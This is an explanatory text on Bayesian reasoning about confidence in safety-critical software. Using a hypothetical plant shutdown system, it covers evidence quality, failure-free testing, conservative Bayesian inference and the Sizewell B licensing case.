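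### What the testers measured and what the assessor infers

Assurance 2.0 separates the claim about something measured from the claim about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by how strongly it supports the useful claim, because even overwhelming evidence for the measured claim can add little support for the useful one.

In their standard example, testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record how much of the program's code the tests exercised. The measured claim is that the tests reached a specified level of coverage. The inferred claim is that there is no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in service, such as a disabled debugging routine left in the program. Such code is dangerous because a fault might cause it to run, with unpredictable results. If tests based only on the requirements exercised all the code, then all of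 it should be there to meet a requirement.

The inference needs a sideclaim, that the testers measured coverage on the code the computer actually executes and not on the source text from which a compiler produced it. Assuming that the coverage record is accurate, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate

confidence in the inferred claim = P(inferred claim | measured claim) × confidence in the sideclaim.

If an assessor puts the first factor at 97% and the sideclaim at 90%, their confidence that there is no unreachable code is about 87%, even though they have no doubt about the coverage figure.

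Evidence can support a claim without supporting what the claim implies. Learning that a card drawn from a full deck is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still one half. The same problem can arise in a safety case when one claim combines two statements, such as "the system passed its acceptance tests and will shut the plant down in an emergency". The test log strongly supports the combined claim because it settles the first half, but it may not support the second. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require adequate support for each part separately.

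Sometimes people misdescribe what was measured. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group where to add armour to its aircraft. The data came only from planes that had survived, which had 1.11 bullet holes per square foot in the engine, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.73 in the fuselage. These counts seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the engine count would be low if planes hit there did not return. Abraham Wald of the group advised putting the armour where there were no holes. A valve supplier that cites the good record of plants still using its valves may have the same problem.

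### The questions assessors ask about quality

Most quality criteria for safety evidence affect the same term in the likelihood ratio, the chance that an inadequate system would have produced the same evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly recommend that assessors ask whether this type of evidence can support the claim, whether this particular item can, and whether they can trust the item to provide the support it appears to provide.

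Some types of evidence have limits that care cannot remove. Tests may not trigger every output, analysis relies on an accurate model, and reviews are subjective and hard to repeat. An individual item of evidence can also have its own flaws. Reviewers may have read the wrong version of the code, or an analysis may have assumed a barrier between two parts of the program that the finished system lacks. To judge trustworthiness, Hawkins and Kelly borrow a technique from hazard analysis. They list the people, tools, procedures and test cases that went into producing the evidence and ask how each could have deviated from what the developers intended. Asking such questions about the shutdown tests reveals several ways an inadequate system could get a clean log.

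| Question about | How an inadequate system could still pass |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The testers ran an earlier version of the program |
| Coverage | No simulated emergency included a blocked outlet |
| Trustworthiness of the results | The oracle accepts valves that close too slowly |
| Independence of the testers | The developers wrote the tests and repeated their own misreading of the specification |
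| Competence of the testers | The testers dismissed a real failure as a simulator glitch |
| Integrity of the tools | The test software records a pass when the simulator crashes |

Independence means different things for testers and for evidence. Testers are independent if they did not build the system. Two items of evidence are independent if, once an assessor knows whether the claim is true, learning one item does not help to predict the other. Using independent testers makes independent evidence more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since two teams can work from the same faulty specification.

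*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with safety experts and on 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. Experienced experts often formed an overall opinion of the evidence first and gave their reasons only when the interviewers pressed them. Those reasons included the competence and independence of the people involved, the process they followed and the tools they used. The checklists also included questions about format, such as whether a hazard log has the expected structure. A dangerous system can have a well-formatted hazard log, so an assessor should expect the answer to that question to have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

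Nair and colleagues turn the answers into a score by dividing confidence in an item into trustworthiness and appropriateness to the claim, which have equal weight in their illustration. Such a score is convenient for a software tool, but it can mislead because neither quality can make up for a lack of the other. Perfectly trustworthy tests of the wrong valve would get full marks for trustworthiness, which is half the score, but their likelihood ratio for the claim about the correct valve might be 1.

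### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Tests, proofs and static analysis examine the product, while training records, signed plans and audit reports describe how people built it. According to *Software Safety Arguments* (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly), most standards prescribe a development process for each integrity level, and developers then justify their software mainly by appealing to the standard. The paper questions the underlying assumption that a stricter process leads to fewer critical failures. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes a large "inductive gap" between assurance of the process and the integrity of the software, and calls for an explicit argument about the product to narrow it.

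The likelihood ratio can express this disagreement. Suppose that 90% of the teams that build adequate shutdown systems can produce a complete set of process records, and that 60% of the teams that build inadequate ones can too. The records then have a ratio of 1.5 and raise the assessor's confidence that a system is adequate from 95% to 96.6%. If only 10% of the teams with inadequate systems could produce them, the ratio would be 9. These percentages are invented. Finding real ones would require comparing the records of many teams with the failure rates of the systems they built, and without such a comparison an assessor has little basis for a high ratio.

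Process evidence can change confidence more when it concerns how other evidence was produced. Hawkins and Kelly distinguish primary evidence, which supports the safety claim directly, from backing evidence, which gives reasons to rely on the primary evidence. The testers' training records are backing evidence. If they make it less likely that the testers overlooked a failure, they increase the likelihood ratio of the test log.

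### Checking that the specification is testable

Even a good tester with good tools can do little with a vague requirement. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010), which applies to off-the-shelf equipment for air traffic services in Britain, therefore allows its method to be used only if the requirements are testable. Its example of a bad requirement limits the probability of "corruption" of radar data to 6 in 10,000 per hour. A tester cannot tell which errors to look for, or how large an error has to be to count. The guidance replaces this requirement with separate ones, such as a limit on how often an aircraft's reported position is wrong by between 2 and 10 nautical miles, and another on how often updates are more than 2 seconds late.

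Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) put figures on the benefit in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and their dependencies that software can use to calculate how evidence about one changes belief in the others. In their example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct, and both the system and the test oracle are based on it. If the specification is correct, the system has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle a 95% chance. If the specification is wrong, those chances fall to 50% and 2%. The test result depends on both the system and the oracle.

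In this model, an incorrect system passes its tests about a third of the time. Much of this problem comes from the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby see no easy way to assess an oracle directly, so they instead require a judgement that the specification is testable before testing begins. A correct specification is rated highly testable 95% of the time, and an incorrect one 20% of the time. If the specification is correct, the chance of a correct oracle is 99% when the specification is highly testable, compared with 70% when it is hard to test.

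| | Testability not checked | Specification judged testable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Chance that a correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | about 3 | about 7.5 |
| Confidence in the system after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Confidence in the system after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The rise from 99.49% to 99.85% reduces doubt from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 670. A testable specification is more likely to be correct, so the check alone raises confidence in the system from 98.51% to 98.90% before anyone runs a test, which improves the odds by a factor of about 1.4. The higher likelihood ratio of a pass improves them by a further factor of about 2.5.

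The check also makes failures more informative. The assessor should then believe that a system that fails its tests is probably incorrect, whereas without the check the system is still more likely to be correct than not, because the failure may well come from an error in the oracle.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe their illustrative inputs as "plucked from the air". The pass rates printed with the example also do not reproduce the 33.07%, since none of those for an incorrect system is above 30%. The model therefore shows how a testability check can work, but not how much one is worth on a real project. Bloomfield and Rushby think similar reasoning may lie behind parts of DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft. One of its objectives is that developers should be able to verify each low-level requirement.

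The developers of the shutdown system might try the same thing by replacing "close the valves promptly when the pressure is excessive" with "close the valves within two seconds of a reading above the limit". An oracle written from the new wording could no longer pass a four-second shutdown. If the ratios in the example applied, an assessor who was 95% confident before seeing the test results would be 98.3% confident after a pass judged against the vague wording, and 99.3% confident after a pass judged against the precise one. Only the second figure meets the regulator's 99%. The person who checks the wording must be free to conclude that it is still too vague.

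## What failure-free testing and operation can show

Once the plant's shutdown system has a precise specification, its developers can simulate emergencies and count the passes. To work out how many passes they need, we assume for now that the test oracle never makes a mistake, the simulated emergencies match real ones, the tests are independent and nobody changes the program.

### How confidence grows with clean tests

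Let *p* be the system's pfd. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To turn this into confidence, the assessor needs a prior, which states how probable each value of *p* seemed before the tests. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, confidence that *p* is below a bound *b* after *n* clean tests is the area under the curve (1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to *b*, divided by the area from 0 to 1. This works out as

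confidence = 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹.

| Clean tests | Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 700 | 50% | 7% |
| 2,300 | 90% | 21% |
| 4,602 | 99% | 37% |
| 46,049 | over 99.99% | 99% |

At 99% confidence, the number of failure-free tests needed is roughly 4.6/*b*, where *b* is the claimed limit on the probability of failure per test. A claim ten times stricter therefore needs about ten times as many tests. If each simulated emergency takes ten minutes, the 4,602 tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 take 32 days, and the 46,049 for 1 in 10,000 take most of a year. Raising confidence in the 1 in 1,000 claim from 99% to 99.9% takes only about 2,300 more failure-free tests.

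The same test results support any pfd claim at some level of confidence, so a developer can always quote a lower pfd by accepting more doubt. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, points out that 4,602 failure-free tests also give 90% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 2,000, and 50% confidence in one below about 1 in 6,700.

### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

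Rules for large passenger aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually take this to mean about one failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

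They show that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of another *t* clean hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 1 in 2 chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000, and about a one in a million chance of another billion. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing first, which would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby note that running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

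Finding and correcting faults does not avoid the problem, because faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

Fast computers have since made it practical to simulate huge numbers of tests. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had made it easier to run enough tests, but said that doubt about the test equipment and the oracle then becomes more important. They also said that the lowest pfd anyone can justify depends on the system and the available evidence, rejecting a common reading of their earlier work that it can never be below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

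### Conservative Bayesian inference

Aircraft are certified, and their safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that design reviews, analysis and proof give assessors prior confidence that the software has few or no critical faults, and testing adds to that confidence.

Bayes' rule can combine the two, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one (*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, 2013). People judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but no expert has learned the true pfds of many critical programs.

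Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this program has no dangerous faults" or "I am 80% sure that its pfd is below 1 in 10,000." Many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the worst answer after the observed test results, so the true answer can be no worse if the stated belief is justified.

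Strigini and Povyakalo solve the case in which the assessor has only one belief, a probability *f* that the program is free of dangerous faults. They prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single pfd, *q*. After *n* clean demands, the chance of surviving *m* more is then

[*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The denominator is the probability of surviving the demands so far, and the numerator is the probability of surviving both those and the future ones. The worst case is the *q* that makes this fraction smallest. It lies between 0 and 1, because at 0 the faults would never cause a failure, and at 1 a single passed test would prove the system fault-free. For *f* = 90%, 4,600 clean tests and 4,600 future emergencies, the worst *q* is about 1 in 6,400. A fault that causes failures this rarely has roughly an even chance of escaping the tests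 and then roughly an even chance of causing a failure later.

The formula gives these worst-case chances of surviving a future period without failure:

| Initial belief that the program is fault-free | Future period one-tenth as long as the clean record | Equally long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.4% |

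Bloomfield and Rushby correctly say of the last of these results that, with 95% prior confidence, *n* clean hours make another 10*n* likely, but most of that forecast comes from the prior. A fault-free program survives any period, so the assessor could have forecast survival with 95% confidence before running any tests. The clean record cuts the worst-case chance of failure from 5% to 3.6% over the long period and to 0.2% over the short one.

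Strigini and Povyakalo argue that a uniform prior for a faulty program's probability of failure is less cautious than it looks. The prior implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average, but a few passes are enough to rule out a program that bad. Suppose that *f*, the probability that the program is fault-free, is 90% before testing, and the shutdown system then passes 1,000 tests. With the uniform prior, the chance of a failure in the next 100 emergencies is about 1 in 100,000. With the worst-case prior, it is about 1 in 270.

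Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to assessors who can say how likely the pfd is to lie in each of several ranges. In one example, they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. An assessor who wants 99% confidence that the system will survive its next 46 demands needs 4,602 clean tests with the full uniform prior, but 46,861 with only those three probabilities. The extra tests, about 42,000, are needed because the assessor no longer relies on details of the prior that nobody had justified. They add that a prior is conservative only for a particular question, so an assessor who asks a different one has to find the worst prior again.

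A single failure proves that the program is not fault-free, and an assessor whose only stated belief was about fault-freeness must then assume the worst, a pfd close to 1. No number of later passes can justify a lower pfd unless the assessor can also defend some belief about how bad a faulty program would be. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, people normally withdraw it, find the cause and make a new argument.

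The method's weak point is the evidence for *f*. One source is the developers' record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone with no other information should give the next attempt an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Reaching 90% would take eight fault-free products in a row, and 95% would take eighteen. Even then, nobody can be certain that the earlier products were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without trouble. Formal proof is another source, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

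### Wider use in stages

A type of airliner may make between 100 million and a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide 1,000. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) considers whether 90% confidence that a type has no faults would be enough, since it guarantees at least a 90% chance of a lifetime without failures. He objects that an authority that certified ten types on this basis should expect one of them to have faults, so it also needs some assurance that a faulty type would not crash.

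His solution is to forecast a shorter period at a time. On the first day, the authority needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without a critical failure, the added flights lengthen the record, which then supports a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six months.

Longer stages reach a given number of flights in fewer stages, but each has a lower worst-case chance of being completed without a failure. Suppose the authority starts with 95% confidence that the system is fault-free and a record of 1,000 clean flights. If each stage is ten times as long as the record so far, the total passes 100 million flights after five stages, and the worst-case chance of completing each stage without a failure is 96.4%. If each stage is as long as the record so far, that chance rises to 98.7%, but passing 100 million flights takes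 17 stages.

Rushby believes this reasoning explains why aircraft certification has worked, although authorities did not make these calculations at the time. His account also relies on the response when a fault appears. Investigators study every incident, and the authority can order repairs or ground the fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems. Rushby cites a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

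Bloomfield and colleagues suggested something similar for safety integrity levels. A system could get a provisional level that reflects the initial doubt, and a better one after a period of operation. They point out that the risk analysis would have to include the early period, when the risk is greater. This staged approach also depends on gathering experience quickly. Airliners make many flights a day, but a shutdown system that faces one real emergency a year would take centuries to build a useful record, so its developers have to rely mainly on simulation.

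### How remaining doubt can dominate the risk

All of these figures depend on an argument that might be wrong. The rule of total probability includes both possibilities:

P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(failure if the argument is wrong) × P(wrong).

The worst-case formula from earlier, (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, has the same form, and treats the doubt *x* that the pfd is below *y* as certain failure. With *y* = 0.0001 and *x* = 1%, the expected pfd is

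0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0101,

about a hundred times the claimed figure. The earlier example, with a claim of 1 in 1,000 and the same doubt, gave about 0.011. So making the claim ten times stricter, which takes some 41,000 more tests, lowers the worst case by only 8%. Halving the doubt would almost halve it.

This worst case is too pessimistic for the doubt that testing addresses. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior and sees 4,602 tests without a failure still has 1% doubt that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. But the assessor cannot believe that the system always fails, because it has passed every test. After *n* tests without a failure, the assessor's expected pfd is 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 0.0002 here.

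Conclusions from failure-free tests depend on assumptions about the testing. For example, if the oracle, which decides whether each test passed, passes everything, a system that always fails would still pass every test. Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 1993 that assessors estimate the probability that each assumption holds and, at the least, treat the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. If the assessor of the shutdown system is 99% sure that the oracle is correct, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) rises from 0.0002 to 0.0102, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the oracle is wrong.

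An assessor can reduce that figure by finding out how bad the system could be if the main argument is wrong. Suppose engineers time the real valves by hand in 28 trials, and the valves close quickly enough every time. With a uniform prior, that gives 95% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10, without relying on the suspect oracle. If the assessor could be sure of that bound, the expected pfd would fall to about 0.0012. A small independent test can therefore be more useful than tens of thousands of extra simulator runs.

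Rushby uses a version of the formula in which the argument is that the program is fault-free. The risk is zero if that is right, so

pfd = (pfd if the program is faulty) × (1 − *f*).

Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that every program was faulty, so they demanded enough tests to show a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. Rushby argues that if they had accepted 90% confidence that a program was fault-free, tests for 1 in 100 would have been enough, reducing the number of failure-free tests from about 4,600 to about 460. He acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a full treatment has to justify separating the two judgements.

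### The Sizewell B protection system

Assessors had to deal with such doubt at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to Littlewood, the reactor needed protection that would fail in no more than 1 in 10 million demands. The designers divided this between a software-based primary system, with a target of 1 in 10,000, and a hardwired secondary system, with a target of 1 in 1,000. Together these targets meet the requirement if the two systems fail independently, because their failure probabilities can then be multiplied.

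The safety case for the primary system included evidence about how the developers had produced the software, test results and extensive static analysis. The case relied heavily on expert judgement about how to combine this evidence. The regulators were not confident enough to accept a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but would accept 1 in 1,000, which left the overall failure probability ten times too high. They licensed the station after the secondary system was judged ten times better than previously thought, which allowed the two systems to exchange targets.

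Littlewood praises the regulators as honest and extremely competent, but asks how confident they were in each figure, how confident they needed to be, and what happened to the remaining doubt. They seem to have had some confidence in 1 in 10,000, so they claimed 1 in 1,000 and treated it as certain. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, this step requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure.

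By 2007, nobody had reported a software failure in operation at Sizewell B. This is reassuring, but protection systems seldom have to act. Even 100 demands without a failure would give an assessor with a uniform prior only about 10% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. Requirements have since become stricter. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system of a proposed reactor, the UK EPR, had to achieve a pfd of 1 in a billion.

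### What the figures assume

Every figure so far depends on the four assumptions made at the start, and real projects meet none of them perfectly.

The test inputs must be representative, meaning that each kind of emergency comes up about as often in testing as in service. If blocked outlets cause half of the real emergencies but only 1% of the simulated ones, 4,602 failure-free tests include about 46 blocked outlets, too few to show much about how the program handles the most common emergency. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a belief that the program is fault-free carries over better to another plant, because it doesn't depend on how often each kind of demand occurs. The new plant must still make the same kinds of demand and need the same responses.

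The trials also have to be independent. Real emergencies can come in clusters, as when one cooling failure sets off three pressure alarms in an hour. Three passes in such similar conditions are weaker evidence than three passes in separate emergencies. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly affect the conclusions.

The oracle must be correct, and a very long run without recorded failures can be a reason to suspect that it isn't. In operation, the oracle is whoever decides afterwards whether the system acted properly. If the valves close and nothing happens, it may be unclear whether there was a real emergency. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a related problem, in which records show that software failed but not whether it missed a danger or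 raised a false alarm. They find that assessors who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

Finally, the system must stay the same, so a software update undermines the whole record. A correction can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Suppose the shutdown system fails its 3,000th test and the developers correct the fault. Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which Salako and Muhammad discuss, shows that keeping the failure on the record and assuming the correction changed nothing is more cautious than starting again from zero. Starting again would take 4,602 clean tests. With the failure kept on the record, an assessor with a uniform prior who wants 99% confidence that the system will handle the next 46 demands without failing needs 9,229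 tests in all, or 6,229 more.

When a system is updated without having failed, the question is instead how much of its failure-free record still counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue against either keeping all of it or discarding all of it. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to an automated vehicle that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, worst-case confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

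That example involves a change of season with the same software, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Applying the same approach to an update would require a justified belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. For a small change to the shutdown program, the developers might support that belief by repeating the formal verification and showing that the change affects nothing else. If they cannot support it, the assessor has to treat the updated program as a new system with no test record.

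## When further supporting evidence lowers confidence

A long run of clean tests can leave an assessor less confident in a shutdown system than before, and a successful proof can weaken a case that already had good test results. An assessor who reasons correctly loses confidence whenever the evidence is more probable if the claim is false than if it is true (a likelihood ratio below 1). A good result can meet that condition if some unlikely mistake, such as a broken test oracle, would make that result more likely than a safe system would.

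### What a second leg is supposed to add

The case for the plant's shutdown system has a testing leg and a formal verification leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe other pairings. At Sizewell B, one leg relied on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished software. Sometimes two teams analyse the same evidence separately, and each analysis forms a leg. The reasoning is similar to that for building a protection system with two differently designed channels, so that either can shut down the plant if the other fails.

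Suppose an assessor has two testing legs. In each, there is a 10% chance that the assumptions are false, and 10% doubt about the claim even if they are true. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, one leg gives confidence of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With two legs, let *r* be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound legs are worth no more than one, which gives

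confidence = 0.9 × (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 1%, as it would be if the assumptions were independent, confidence rises to 89.1%. If *r* is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, *r* is 10% and the second leg adds nothing.

Testing and proof make a better pair, because a proof with true assumptions leaves no doubt. With the same 10% figures and independent assumptions, testing alone gives 81% confidence, proof alone 90% and the two together 98.1%. But if one mistake in the specification would falsify both sets of assumptions, the same formula gives 90%, no more than proof alone. Bloomfield and Littlewood think full independence is unlikely. Engineers who discovered that their tests did not represent real operation would probably also doubt that they had captured the requirements correctly.

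In these calculations, a second leg may fail to raise confidence but never lowers it, because the chance of a false assumption stays at 10% whatever the evidence shows. A real assessor would revise that figure, since thousands of tests without a failure are evidence about the oracle as well as the system.

### Littlewood and Wright's model

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a Bayesian belief network that allows for this. The specification and the oracle can each be correct or incorrect, and they can be wrong together, as they might be if the testers wrote the oracle from the specification. An incorrect specification also makes a high pfd more likely. The assessor then learns that *n* tests produced no failures and that the program passed verification against its specification. Four rules determine how probable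 these results were.

- If the oracle is correct, a system with a pfd of *s* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ.
- If the oracle is incorrect, every system passes every test.
- If the specification is correct, a fault-free program nearly always passes verification and a faulty one seldom does. The assessor chooses both probabilities.
- If the specification is incorrect, every program passes verification.

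Littlewood and Wright meant the rules for an incorrect oracle and an incorrect specification to be cautious, so the rules give the system no credit for passing a defective check. They then derived a formula for the assessor's doubt, with twelve inputs that represent the assessor's beliefs. They wanted a formula so that they could see why the answer came out as it did. Most users of belief networks instead enter one set of numbers into a software tool and read off the answer.

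In the paper's most encouraging example, the specification has a 65% chance of being correct, the oracle has a 50% chance, and the system passes 4,602 tests. Doubt that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000 is 0.12 with verification alone, 0.12 with testing alone, and 0.045 with both, so combining them removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt left by either alone.

Much of that gain comes from an odd assumption in the printed inputs, that the oracle is more likely to be correct if the specification is wrong (71%) than if it is right (38%). One would expect the opposite if testers wrote the oracle from the specification. If we keep the 65% chance that the specification is right and the 50% chance that the oracle is correct, but reverse the association between them, the formula gives a doubt of 0.091 with both legs, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the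 doubt.

Another of Littlewood and Wright's examples has a more natural association between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle. Each has an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Doubt is 0.12 with verification alone, 0.074 with testing alone and 0.062 with both. As the association gets stronger, adding verification to testing reduces doubt by less and eventually increases it. If the specification and the oracle are always right or wrong together, testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.088, and adding the successful verification raises it to 0.104. Littlewood and Wright suggest that such a strong association may be implausible, but the other inputs are unremarkable.

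### Two larger reversals

Confidence can fall further even when the argument has only one leg. In one example, the assessor starts out 99.583% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.803%.

The assessor had expected a correctly specified system to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 2,500. At that rate, 17,921 tests should produce about seven failures. The chance of seeing none is about 1 in 400 if the oracle works, but a broken oracle is certain to report none. A failure-free result therefore raises the chance that the oracle is broken from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor believes that a broken oracle usually accompanies a wrong specification, and that a wrong specification usually accompanies a dangerous system, so the assessor's confidence in the system falls.

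Successful verification can lower confidence in the same way. One assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct and that the program has a fault, but one minor enough to keep the pfd below 1 in 1,000. A successful verification then surprises the assessor, because it should have found the fault. The most likely explanation is that the specification is wrong, so confidence drops from 99.97% to 77%.

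The second reversal involves both legs, and each of them raises confidence when it is the only evidence.

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 0.9659 | 3.9% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 0.999627 | 0.04% |
| Both | 0.9671 | 3.7% |

At the start, nearly all of the 20% doubt is about a bad program written to a correct specification. Either leg can remove that doubt. But with these inputs, a successful verification is over 100 times as probable if the specification is wrong as if it is correct, so it raises the chance of a wrong specification from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 26. For an assessor who has no test results, the benefit of ruling out most bad programs outweighs this added doubt. Clean tests have already ruled those programs out, so for an assessor who has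 them, the verification adds little except doubt about the specification.

The order in which the reports arrive does not affect the final figure. An assessor who has read both cannot return to 0.999627 by ignoring the verification, because their beliefs imply 0.9671 once they know about it. Developers who understood this might prefer not to submit the verification.

Littlewood and Wright also searched for the opposite case, in which clean tests undo part of the gain from a verification that raised confidence. They found none and suspect their model rules it out. They did find an example in which clean tests added almost nothing as a second leg. Alone, 19,921 clean tests raise confidence from 0.591 to 0.708, but after a successful verification they raise it only from 0.67018 to 0.67025.

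A protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down the plant, is at least as reliable as its better channel. The comparison with safety arguments fails because two legs of an argument together don't always justify as much confidence as the stronger leg alone.

### A small example

The same effect appears with much simpler beliefs. Suppose the assessor of the plant's shutdown system considers only two possibilities. With 99.9% probability, the oracle works and the pfd is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, so the claim is true. With 0.1% probability, the oracle passes everything and the claim is false.

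The system now passes 10,000 tests. If the oracle works, the chance of that is 0.9995¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067. If the oracle is broken, it is 1. Confidence in the claim becomes

(0.999 × 0.0067) / (0.999 × 0.0067 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 87%.

At a pfd of 1 in 2,000, the assessor should have seen about five failures. Such a clean record is hard to explain unless the oracle is faulty, so the assessor's probability that it is faulty has risen from a negligible level to 13%.

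Now suppose the assessor moves half of the probability to a third possibility, that the oracle works and the system has no faults. A fault-free system passes every test, so a clean record is less surprising than before. After 10,000 tests, confidence is 99.8%, and further tests hardly change it.

Both versions leave out the ordinary reason for testing, which is that the system may be bad in a way a working oracle would reveal. The last column of the table adds this third possibility, with a 5% chance and a pfd of 0.005.

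| Clean tests | Original beliefs | Half the probability on a fault-free system | Original beliefs plus a 5% chance of a detectably bad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 4,602 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 99.8% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 4% | 99.8% | 4% |

In the last column the first thousand or so tests do what tests should do, and only then does confidence start to fall.

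The general condition is that clean tests lower confidence when

P(clean record | claim true) < P(clean record | claim false).

A clean record can greatly lower confidence only if the assessor believes both that a system meeting the claim would probably have failed by now and that the claim could be false in a way the tests could not reveal. Belief that the system may be fault-free limits the fall. If the assessor thinks that a system meeting the claim has a probability *f* of being fault-free, a clean record is at least *f* times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. When *f* is one half, the odds against the claim can at most double, which is why doubt in the middle column rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and no further.

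Complete freedom from faults is not essential. Suppose that when the oracle works, the assessor considers every pfd from zero up to 1 in 1,000 equally likely. The 10,000 clean tests then shift belief towards the lowest values, and confidence falls only from 99.9% to 99.0%.

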